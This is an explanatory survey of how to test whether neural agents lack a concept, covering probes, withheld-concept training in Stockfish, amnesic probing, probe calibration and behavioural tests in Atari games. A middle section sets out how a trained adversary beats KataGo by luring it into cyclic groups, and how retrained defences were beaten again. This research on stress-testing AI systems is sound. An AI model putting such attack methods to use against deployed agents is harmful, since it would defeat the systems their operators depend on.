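Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what a particular decoder can do. They give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original in Shannon's sense, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but almost no usable information for a reader without that power.

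Let V be a family of decoders, such as all logistic probes. The *usable information* in the activations is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest average loss, measured in bits, that any decoder in V can achieve without the activations as input. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss with them as input. In the XOR example, the best logistic probe outputs 0.5 everywhere, so usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for logistic probes. For probes with a hidden layer, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

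Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input, just as decryption makes a message readable. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. A layer's activations can therefore contain more usable information about a vase than the camera image does.

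A claim that a concept is absent therefore has to specify which decoders it covers. The survey recommends that any claim about linear representation also specify the network, layer, concept, states and error tolerance. For example, a tester might conclude that logistic probes can extract at most 0.05 bits about "vase ahead" from the second layer of the robot's network, on states from the robot's own trips.

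Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become more accurate with more examples, and that flexible families need more examples than simple ones. The tester also has to find the best decoder in the family. This is straightforward for logistic probes because their loss is convex, but training a neural-network probe can get stuck, so a few failed runs don't prove that the whole family would fail.

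When testing for a missing concept, the most relevant family of probes is the set of functions the agent's later layers could compute. The robot's first layer feeds a second layer of 64 activations and then an output layer, so a probe of the first layer should have one hidden layer of 64 units. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* warns that a larger probe may succeed through its own capacity. That would show only that the information exists, perhaps in a form the robot can't use. If a probe of the matching size fails after the other checks, that is good evidence that the later layers couldn't have used the concept either.

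### Evidence that does establish absence

The clearest case is an agent whose observations contain neither the concept nor anything correlated with it. If the cleaning robot receives only its own position and the dirt's, and vases appear at random without affecting its movements, P and Q are identical in every layer, so TV is 0 and no probe could do better than guessing.

Testers have to rule out every correlate, including past observations if the agent has memory. The blind navigation agent had no touch sensor, yet its memory contained information about collisions, because its position didn't change after a collision the way it did after a free move. If a broken vase slowed the cleaning robot down, a version with memory could detect the breakage in the same way. Withholding a concept's examples during training, as Pálsson and Björnsson did with Stockfish's network, doesn't meet this condition,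 because the network can still receive the concept as input later.

Comparing activations directly can also show that a concept is absent. The tester renders the same room with and without the vase and runs the network on both images. If the activations at some layer are identical, and every path from the input to the output passes through that layer, nothing after it can respond to the vase. A skip connection around the layer or a separate memory could still carry information about the vase, so the tester has to compare those activations too.

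This result applies only to the pairs tested. If the activations are identical within each of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 99% of such pairs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The pairs must come from the range of rooms the claim covers, because a vase far away may not change the activations even if one directly ahead does.

In many networks, the two lists of activations will rarely be exactly equal, but a small enough difference can also guarantee that the agent's action stays the same. Suppose the lists are at most a distance ε apart, and the rest of the network changes each action's score by at most L times that distance. The lead of one action over another can then change by at most 2Lε, which is 0.4 if ε is 0.01 and L is 20. If "forward" leads every other action by more than 0.4 without the vase, the robot will also drive forward with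 the vase there. A sensitive probe might still detect the vase by magnifying the difference, but the robot's existing later layers can't make it turn.

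## What do probes report when a concept was withheld from training?

Probes can sometimes decode a concept about as well from a network trained without it as from one trained with it. In an experiment with a chess network, this happened with four of six concepts.

Withholding a concept from training helps testers check a probe, because they rarely know whether an ordinary agent has learned the concept. If they train a second cleaning robot in rooms without vases, they know it had no chance to learn about vases from experience. They can then compare how often the probe fails on robots trained with vases and on robots trained without them.

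When a concept is withheld from training, researchers can be fairly sure that a probe should report it missing, but not certain. A robot that has learned to steer around bottles and lamps may represent the first vase it sees as another upright object, in a form its later layers could use.

### Six concepts removed from Stockfish

Pálsson and Björnsson ran the chess experiment with Stockfish 15.1. Its evaluation network learns from recorded positions, which in this case came from another program, Leela Chess Zero, so they could withhold a concept by filtering the data. Pálsson extended the official training code to skip every position with the concept and fill the batch with others. Training one network took about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

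They chose fairly rare concepts so that no filter removed more than 14% of the data. The concepts also had to be able to appear and disappear during a game, since otherwise a filter might remove whole types of endgame. They made up one concept, exactly five pawns on dark squares, because they expected it to be irrelevant to good play.

Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. The researchers converted the scores into Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength. A player rated d Elo points below an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) of the available game points, or 45.5% when d is 31.6.

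| Withheld concept | When it is present | Score against regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one player has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | Only one player has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | Only one player has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | Only one player has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
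| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each player has one bishop, on different colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

To check that the filters had specific effects, the researchers estimated how much each network valued each type of piece. The network trained without bishop pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight pair advantages overvalued the second knight. The network trained without queen advantages valued a queen at about half a pawn less than the regular network did. It had evidently still learned a lot about queens, perhaps because positions with two queens against one remained in its data.

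### Probing the restricted networks

The researchers then probed the regular, restricted and untrained networks after their second layer, using positions from human games. They used a linear probe, boosted trees and a neural network with two hidden layers. The probes' training data included examples of every concept, including those withheld from the restricted networks.

Probe accuracy was notably lower on the restricted networks than on the regular one for the queen and bishop pair advantages, the two most important concepts, but similar for the other four. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network's training included the concept.

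The likely reason is that these concepts are combinations of simpler facts that the network still encounters in training. Stockfish's network receives the position of every piece, and only two layers of processing come before the probe. A network trained without examples of a knight pair advantage must still encode where the knights are, and a probe can compute the advantage from that. Training on a concept that strongly affects the evaluation probably makes it easier for a probe to detect, which would explain why accuracy fell for the two most important concepts when they were withheld.

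The researchers also calculated how well probe results correlated with Elo loss, their measure of a concept's importance:

| Probe result | Linear | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on regular network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Regular minus untrained | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Regular minus restricted | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy made each correlation slightly worse, while subtracting the restricted network's accuracy improved all three. In the regular network, the probes were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and knight pair advantages, although losing the first lowered the Elo rating by about twice as many points.

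Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from the results for the other five. With the neural-network probe, the average error was 3.7 points when they used accuracy on the regular network minus accuracy on the restricted one, and 8.8 points when they used accuracy on the regular network alone. An error of 8.8 is little better than the error of about 10.2 points they would get by ignoring the probes and predicting the average loss of the other five concepts.

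These figures are all uncertain because they come from only six concepts. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92, and −0.20 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73. The experiment also tested only one shallow network. A deeper network might discard more information about individual pieces, and probes might then fail more often on withheld concepts.

Each filter also removed more than the concept itself. Filtering out queen advantages, for example, also removed every position with a queen against two rooks, which may explain part of the 31.6-point loss. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed other valuable concepts too. Another useful control would be a network trained after removing the same number of random positions.

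A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, so testers would have to withhold a concept by changing its environment, for instance by deleting vases from the simulator. They would also have to train a second agent, without the concept, to calculate the regular-minus-restricted difference. In chess, testers can have this restricted agent play thousands of games to measure how much the concept matters. Probing would be more valuable for a robot, because finding out through accidents does damage.

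### Withheld properties in language networks

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found a similar result in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so distinguishing tenses could not help. Others were trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The researchers repeated this for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object. They then probed for each property in sentences where it varied. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one type of network, where guessing would score 50%.

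| Property | Ready-made word vectors: property varied | Ready-made word vectors: property constant | New word vectors: property varied | New word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference. Much of the accuracy came from the word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The networks in the first two columns started with vectors already trained on other text, while those in the last two started with random values and learned their own.

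The same thing could happen with a robot whose camera network had been trained on internet photographs. Even if the robot's simulator contained no vases, the network might have learned to recognise them from the photographs. To withhold a concept properly, testers have to remove it from every stage of training.

In a second experiment, the property varied but was irrelevant to the task. A network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers reduced the network from 600 units to 10, it did the task equally well, but the probe became less accurate. A large agent may therefore retain a withheld or irrelevant concept that a smaller one would lose, so testers can't assume that a failure rate measured on small agents applies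 to large ones.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If networks readily retain information they don't need, a failed probe is more surprising than a successful one. But a failed probe is only informative if it would have found the concept had it been there.

### Deleting a concept after training

Retraining is often too expensive, so some researchers delete a concept from the activations of a finished network instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, use this to test whether a network uses the concept. They train a linear probe, delete the direction it relies on, and repeat with new probes until the latest one does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. For a probe with weights w, each activation list z becomes

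z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

If the network then does worse than after the deletion of equally many random directions, they conclude that it used the concept.

In the language network BERT, linear probes identified parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy and the starts of phrases with 85.1%. Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT's internal representations reduced its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 56.5%. Deleting information about phrase starts had almost no effect. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deletion reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy.

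The researchers also restored the part-of-speech labels as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 92.7%, which suggests the missing labels could account for most of the lost accuracy.

Amnesic probing can't directly test a concept that the probe fails to find, because there is no direction to delete. But researchers can use it to make probes fail on purpose. When Elazar and colleagues deleted a simpler set of parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes of that layer failed, but probes of later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Some of the information may have come through BERT's special markers, which were left unchanged, but the later layers probably recovered much of it from a nonlinear code. These results suggest that a network can use information that a linear probe can't detect, contrary to Elazar and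 colleagues' claim that a network can't use information when a probe does no better than chance.

### When deletion removes the wrong thing

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely on unrelated features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the unrelated features too.

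Suppose one of the cleaning robot's activations, z₁, represents vases, and another, z₂, represents rugs. The robot slows down on rugs and ignores vases. These four states are equally common:

| State | z₁ | z₂ | z₂ after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, rug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase, no rug | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| No vase, no rug | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| No vase, rug | −3 | 1 | 2 |

A vase probe that used only z₁ would be right in every state, and the nearest states would be at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that gives both activations equal weight is also always right, but every state is √2 ≈ 1.41 from its boundary. Some training methods choose the probe with the largest distance to the nearest states, which here is the second probe, and logistic training approaches it if it continues long enough without a penalty on the weights. Deleting the second probe's direction replaces z₂ with (z₂ −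 z₁)/2.

The first and third states now have the same value of z₂, although only one has a rug. The robot no longer slows down correctly, so the tester wrongly concludes that it was using the vase activation. Comparing the result with random deletions may not reveal the mistake, because deleting a random direction from a large layer is unlikely to affect z₂ as much.

Kumar and colleagues tested amnesic probing on classifiers that could not have learned to rely on the concept, because it had a single value throughout their training data. Deleting the concept should therefore not have affected their accuracy. Yet on one set of sentence pairs, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept correlated with the correct answers in the data used for deletion. On two sets of Twitter messages, it fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the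 concept.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares Elazar and colleagues' deletion method with two more precise ones. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average activations with and without the concept. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use to detect the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. In two of three tests, the original method did less damage than deleting random directions, so it provided no evidence that the network used the concept. Neither newer method had this problem. The paper recommends starting with mean projection, which is faster.

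Mean projection would also work in the rug example. The average activations are (2, 0) with a vase and (−2, 0) without one, so the projection would delete only z₁. But if rugs were more common in rooms with vases, the averages would also differ in z₂, and deletion would again affect how the robot responds to rugs.

### Calibrating a probe

To interpret a failed probe, a tester needs to know how often the probe fails when the concept is absent and how often it fails when the concept is present. *Bayes' theorem* combines these rates with the tester's initial estimate that the concept is absent, called the *prior*:

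P(absent | fail) = P(fail | absent) P(absent) / [P(fail | absent) P(absent) + P(fail | present) P(present)]

Suppose the tester trains 20 robots in rooms without vases and 20 in rooms where they must avoid vases to earn their reward. The probe fails on 18 of the first group and 3 of the second, failure rates of 0.9 and 0.15. The tester's prior for a new robot is 0.2. These numbers are invented, as is the alternative in the last column, where the probe fails on only half the robots without the concept.

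| | Failure rate if absent: 0.9 | Failure rate if absent: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent and probe fails | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Concept present and probe fails | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 |
| Chance of absence after a failure | 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.22 ≈ 0.45 |
| Chance of absence after a success | 0.02 / 0.70 ≈ 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.78 ≈ 0.13 |

In the first case, a failed probe triples the chance that the concept is absent, but only to 60%. In the second, the concept is more likely to be present than absent even after the probe fails. The Stockfish experiment makes the second case plausible, because the probes were about as accurate on four of the restricted networks as on the regular one.

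The prior matters as much as the rates. If the tester had initially assigned a 50% probability to the concept being absent, perhaps because vases never affected the new robot's reward, the same failure would raise that probability to 86% in the first case.

Twenty robots per group give only rough estimates. The 95% intervals for the two failure rates run from about 0.68 to 0.99 and from 0.03 to 0.38. Within these intervals, the chance that the concept is absent after a failure could be from about 0.3 to 0.9. If each robot took 12 hours to train, as Stockfish's network did, training all 40 on one graphics card would take 20 days.

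The first rate will also be too low if some of the robots trained without vases represent them anyway. Suppose eight of the 20 do, because they learned about similar objects. The probe would then fail on about 60% of the group (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15). A tester who took this as the failure rate for absent concepts would calculate a 50% chance that the concept is absent when the probe fails, instead of 60%.

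The calibration robots should resemble the new one in size, design and training, and the tester should use the same probe, layer and number of states for all of them. If retraining with and without vases isn't possible, the tester could calibrate the probe on another object of similar size, but the rates may not carry over to vases.

Testers should also check whether probe failures are independent before combining them. A failure is six times as likely when the concept is absent as when it is present (0.9 / 0.15). If two probes with these rates failed independently, their failures would raise the chance of absence from 20% to 90%. But two linear probes of the same layer would miss the same nonlinear code, so the second failure may add almost no evidence. The tester should count how often both probes fail on the same calibration robot and use those joint rates in the formula.

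## What does the agent's behaviour add to a failed probe?

A failed probe is stronger evidence that a concept is missing if the agent also makes the mistakes we would expect without the concept. Researchers look for such mistakes with *behavioural tests*, which are situations designed to require the concept for correct action. For the cleaning robot, a tester might put a vase in its path and watch whether it goes around. The robot's behaviour depends on its whole network, including any layers and memory that the tester didn't probe. But an agent can pass such a test without having the concept or fail despite having it.

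| Probe | Behavioural test | What this supports | Main alternative | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Passes | The agent represents and uses the concept | It relies on something that accompanies the concept | Change the representation and see whether the action changes |
| Succeeds | Fails | The agent ignores or misuses the concept | The probe computes the concept itself | Compare with simpler probes and the raw input, then change the representation |
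| Fails | Passes | The probe missed the concept | Search or a correlated cue produced the right action | Switch off the search, remove the cue and try stronger probes |
| Fails | Fails | The concept is missing | The probe missed it, and the agent has no reason to act on it | Repeat the test where the mistake costs the agent reward |

How much a failed test adds depends on whether the agent had a reason to pass. In the calibration example, a failed probe raised the chance that the robot lacks the concept from 20% to 60%. The tester now adds a behavioural test, again with invented failure rates:

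| | Breaking a vase is free | Breaking a vase costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails if the concept is absent | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot fails if the concept is present | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of absence if it fails | 61% | 93% |
| Chance of absence if it passes | 43% | 8% |

Driving through a vase is strong evidence that a robot lacks the concept if breaking the vase loses it points, but adds almost nothing if there is no penalty, because then nearly every robot does it. The calculation assumes the probe and the behavioural test go wrong for unrelated reasons. If a chair often hides the vase from the camera, both will fail together and the 93% figure will be too high.

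If the robot's reward ignores vases, the tester can add a penalty for breaking them and retrain only the output layer. If the robot then avoids vases in new rooms, the other layers must already have represented them in a usable form.

### Cyclic groups in KataGo

A very strong Go agent repeatedly failed a test that beginners can pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent, the adversary, to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a network with a tree search. The adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

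The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo when KataGo's search took 4,096 steps (*visits*) before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. They had also added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, because a previous adversary had won by luring it into ending the game. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs.

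Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The adversary lures KataGo into building a *cyclic group*, a closed loop of connected stones, and then slowly surrounds it.

In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began to encircle KataGo's stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved them at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In most games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

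KataGo's network receives liberty counts as part of its input, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake. More search helped only a little. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Other programs share the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help.

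### Does the network miss the danger or misread the loop?

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the loop. The change affected the score by at most one point and didn't alter the best moves, any group's liberties, or which groups would survive. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

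The researchers ran the network on both positions without search and compared the activations. At layer 25, they were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 *channels* differed across the whole board. A channel here is a grid of activations with one for each point of the board. The researchers then made several further comparisons:

- The same channels differed in a simpler pair of positions that they had built by hand.
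- The channels differed less when the cyclic group was safe anyway.
- They showed nothing unusual when the loop was already broken in both positions.
- They also differed between KataGo and a later version that had trained on cyclic positions.

One interpretation is that the network lacks a correct concept of a living group, meaning a group that the opponent can't capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that information travels around the loop and the network doesn't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Its method of judging safety would work on ordinary groups but fail on loops. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go agents "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn.

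The other interpretation is that the network detects the loop but makes the wrong inference from it. Closing the loop changes KataGo's evaluation even though the rest of the position stays almost the same, so something in the network must respond to it. This would be a case of misuse, like the robot that treats a vase as a sign of dirt.

The activation comparison is inconclusive, because a channel that carried only the network's estimate of who is winning could produce the same pattern. It would change a lot when closing the loop changes the estimate, less when the group is safe either way, and hardly at all when there is no loop. The sign of these activations also depends on whose turn it is, as we might expect if they carried such an estimate. Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may not be the source of the error, because the version trained on cyclic positions already differs markedly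 from the original around layer 21. They compared only a few pairs and didn't change the channels to see whether the evaluation changed too.

Both interpretations could be partly right, because "closed loop" and "group that the opponent can capture" are different concepts. The second is the safety concept here, and a probe could test for it directly. Researchers would need many cyclic groups, half of them doomed and half safe, with the same range of liberty counts in each half. If a probe could tell doomed groups from safe ones where KataGo's evaluation is wrong, the network would contain the information without using it properly. If the probe failed on loops but worked on ordinary groups, that would support the view that the network lacks the concept for loops. A brief search found no later study of KataGo's internals.

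### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about one in 1,250 training games from cyclic positions. Wu chose these by hand and included pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won about 6% of games against KataGo's largest network when the network played without search, and none of 400 games when it played with search.

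Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as in its original training. The adversary won 188 of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing cyclic groups.

Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo after more of this training and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all of them:

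| Version attacked | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
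| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The new cyclic attacks used loops of different sizes or with different stones inside. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variants equally well. If KataGo had a general concept of a closed loop and only drew the wrong conclusion from it, we might expect training to correct the mistake for every loop. Instead, the defences worked well against familiar attacks and poorly against new ones. This suggests that the network has no general concept of a cyclic group, though training might instead have added narrow exceptions without changing an existing concept.

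The transformer's losses suggest that convolution isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect *self-play*, in which the program learns by playing against itself. An opponent with the same weakness rarely exploits it, so misjudging a loop barely reduces the program's reward during training.

### Passing without the concept

Some of KataGo's wins show why a passed test can mislead. The expert on Wang and colleagues' team examined ten of them. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway.

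An early version of KataGo also survived more often as the adversary changed its methods during training. The expert attributes this to the version's tendency to make defensive moves when it was far ahead, some of which happened to save the threatened group. Similarly, the cleaning robot could pass a vase test if it always kept close to the walls. A tester should run the same test without the vase. If the robot takes the same detour, it isn't responding to the vase.

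Search can produce the right action too, as it did for the Hex agent. Attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits usually worked only when the capture was at least three moves away, probably because the search found nearer captures. So testers should run the test with and without search.

### Pong agents that watch the wrong paddle

An agent can also act correctly by following a correlated cue. In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and an agent should move its paddle to meet the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents may follow the opponent's paddle instead.

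They found this with a *concept bottleneck*, a stage of the agent at which every value stands for a named concept. Their agent works in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A decision tree chooses an action from these values. The researchers first train a small neural network by reinforcement learning and then convert it into the tree.

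The tree's decisions are easy to follow. In Pong, the tree chose actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle had a correlation of 0.996 with the height of the ball.

The researchers then hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. The scores of the bottleneck agent and of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not indicated this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

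Hiding the paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself disrupt the network. A second test avoids this problem by keeping everything visible but making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on several agents. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21.

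| Training method | Normal opponent | Opponent that stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The first three agents lost badly even though the ball moved as before. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error, so that agent probably relies less on the opponent's paddle. The game is still winnable. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 18.1 for PPO agents that trained against the motionless opponent from the start.

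The correlation also limits what a probe can show. If a network represented only the opponent's paddle, a linear probe for the ball's height could still reach an r² of about 0.99 (0.996²) in normal play. To find out whether the network represents the ball, researchers would have to train and test the probe on games in which the opponent stands still. They can't learn this from the behavioural test alone, because an agent may represent the ball and still follow the paddle.

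Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues fixed their bottleneck agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. It then scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. But leaving vases off such a list creates much the same fault as using a sensor that can't detect them.

### Easier Atari games

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on versions of 17 Atari games that they had altered by overwriting values in the game's memory. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so a lower score is less likely to reflect a harder game. They also had over 120 people each practise one of 15 games and then play an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

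In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road without being hit. When the researchers stopped all the cars, the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8, and a DQN variant's fell from 34 to almost zero, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. The agents that failed had evidently learned a strategy that depends on moving traffic. They may have used the pattern of passing cars to decide when to move, without a separate concept of whether the way ahead is clear.

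In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks. Colouring all the blocks red did not hurt the PPO agent's score, but colouring the ball and paddle red cut it from 391 to 4. The agent sees the game in shades of grey, so its representation of the ball or the paddle seems to depend on brightness. A robot could similarly recognise dark vases but miss pale ones, and a probe trained and tested only on dark vases would not reveal this.

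Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts. The Pong result supports this conclusion well, because the researchers had identified the cue beforehand and changed only its relation to the ball. In most other games, a drop in score shows that the agent depends on something that changed, but not which concept it lacks. New colours or layouts may disturb the activations so much that later layers can't use a concept they normally rely on.

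### Failing with the concept

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo must climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The drop alone doesn't prove that the agent failed to understand where it was meant to go.

Reward better explains why the agents don't reach the joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing to the joey, and the agents in *HackAtari* never received a reward during training for finishing the level. Even agents trained without monkeys scored 0, because they never discovered that reward. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues' bottleneck agent also failed to finish levels at first, although it received a list of on-screen objects and their positions. It finished them once they added a reward for moving towards the joey. Its earlier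 failure therefore probably reflected indifference, like the Hex agent's wasted moves in games it was already winning.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studied a maze-solving agent that failed for another reason. The agent had trained in mazes with cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it but often headed for the corner. A tester who saw only this behaviour might think that the agent had learned "top right" and had no concept of cheese.

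But the researchers found eleven channels in the agent's network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing these channels, they could partly control where the agent went, much as others redirected the Sokoban agent by changing its plan. The network therefore represents the cheese's position and uses it to some extent, but the agent also tends to head for the corner. It needs to train in mazes where the cheese and the corner are far apart.

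## How does one pick which concepts to test?

Testers need a list of candidate concepts, ranked by how much harm an agent could do without each one. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can test only for a concept that someone has defined, and the most dangerous gap may be one that nobody has named. For example, testers had little reason to probe KataGo's network for cyclic groups, which are closed loops of stones, until an adversary beat KataGo by capturing them.

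### Where candidates come from

The easiest way to get concepts is to take them from lists that experts have already written. The AlphaZero study took many of its concepts from the chess engine Stockfish, along with the code to compute them. But experts write these lists for their own purposes, so the lists may omit safety concepts. Stockfish's concepts describe what wins chess games, and a robot engineer's list might include "battery low" and "wheel slipping" but nothing about people asleep on the floor.

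A hazard analysis starts from the harm. Safety engineers ask how each thing a system does could go wrong. In one common method, HAZOP, they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each function. If the function is a cleaning robot's driving to the next square, "late" might suggest that the robot brakes too late for a person stepping into its path. But analysts can list only hazards they can imagine in the places they know. A brief search found no study that used a formal hazard analysis to choose which concepts to probe for in an agent.

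Testers need less imagination when they pick concepts from recorded errors and near misses. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs to find out what a robot policy represented when it went wrong. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the internal feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, the method reports that the policy decided to close too early. A tester could collect the concepts that were inactive before many failures and probe for those.

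However, the records depend on what counts as an error. Ahmed and colleagues count a run as failed if the robot never reaches the last stage of its task, so a robot that knocked over a vase and then put the bowl on the plate would count as successful. Records also contain only accidents that have happened or nearly happened.

Language models can quickly list many candidate concepts. Raman and colleagues mention this approach, though the examples they cite come mostly from image classification. A language model asked what a cleaning robot should avoid might list vases, cables, pets and wet floors. Such a list probably over-represents hazards that people often write about, and it may include items that nobody can label, such as "objects of sentimental value".

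Comparing two lists from different sources gives a rough estimate of how many concepts are missing from both. Suppose a hazard analysis yields 20 concepts and the accident records yield 15, with 10 in common. The hazard analysis then includes two thirds of the concepts in the records. If the sources are independent, it should include about two thirds of all the concepts, so its 20 suggest a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 between them, which leaves about five unnamed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. Real lists tend to omit the same unfamiliar hazards, so the true total is probably higher.

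### Decision-relevant selection

Raman and colleagues choose concepts for a different purpose. They build agents that see only a short list of yes-or-no concepts, and want the list that costs the agent least reward. Their method, decision-relevant selection, picks at most k concepts so that states with different action values remain distinguishable. It minimises

Σ D(s, s′) (1 − Y(s, s′))

over pairs of states. D is the Q-distance, the largest difference between the two states' action values. Y is 1 if at least one chosen concept has different values in the two states, and 0 otherwise. Every pair that the chosen concepts fail to separate therefore adds its Q-distance to the total. The method also requires the concepts to separate a set share of the pairs that have different best actions, which was 75% in most of the experiments.

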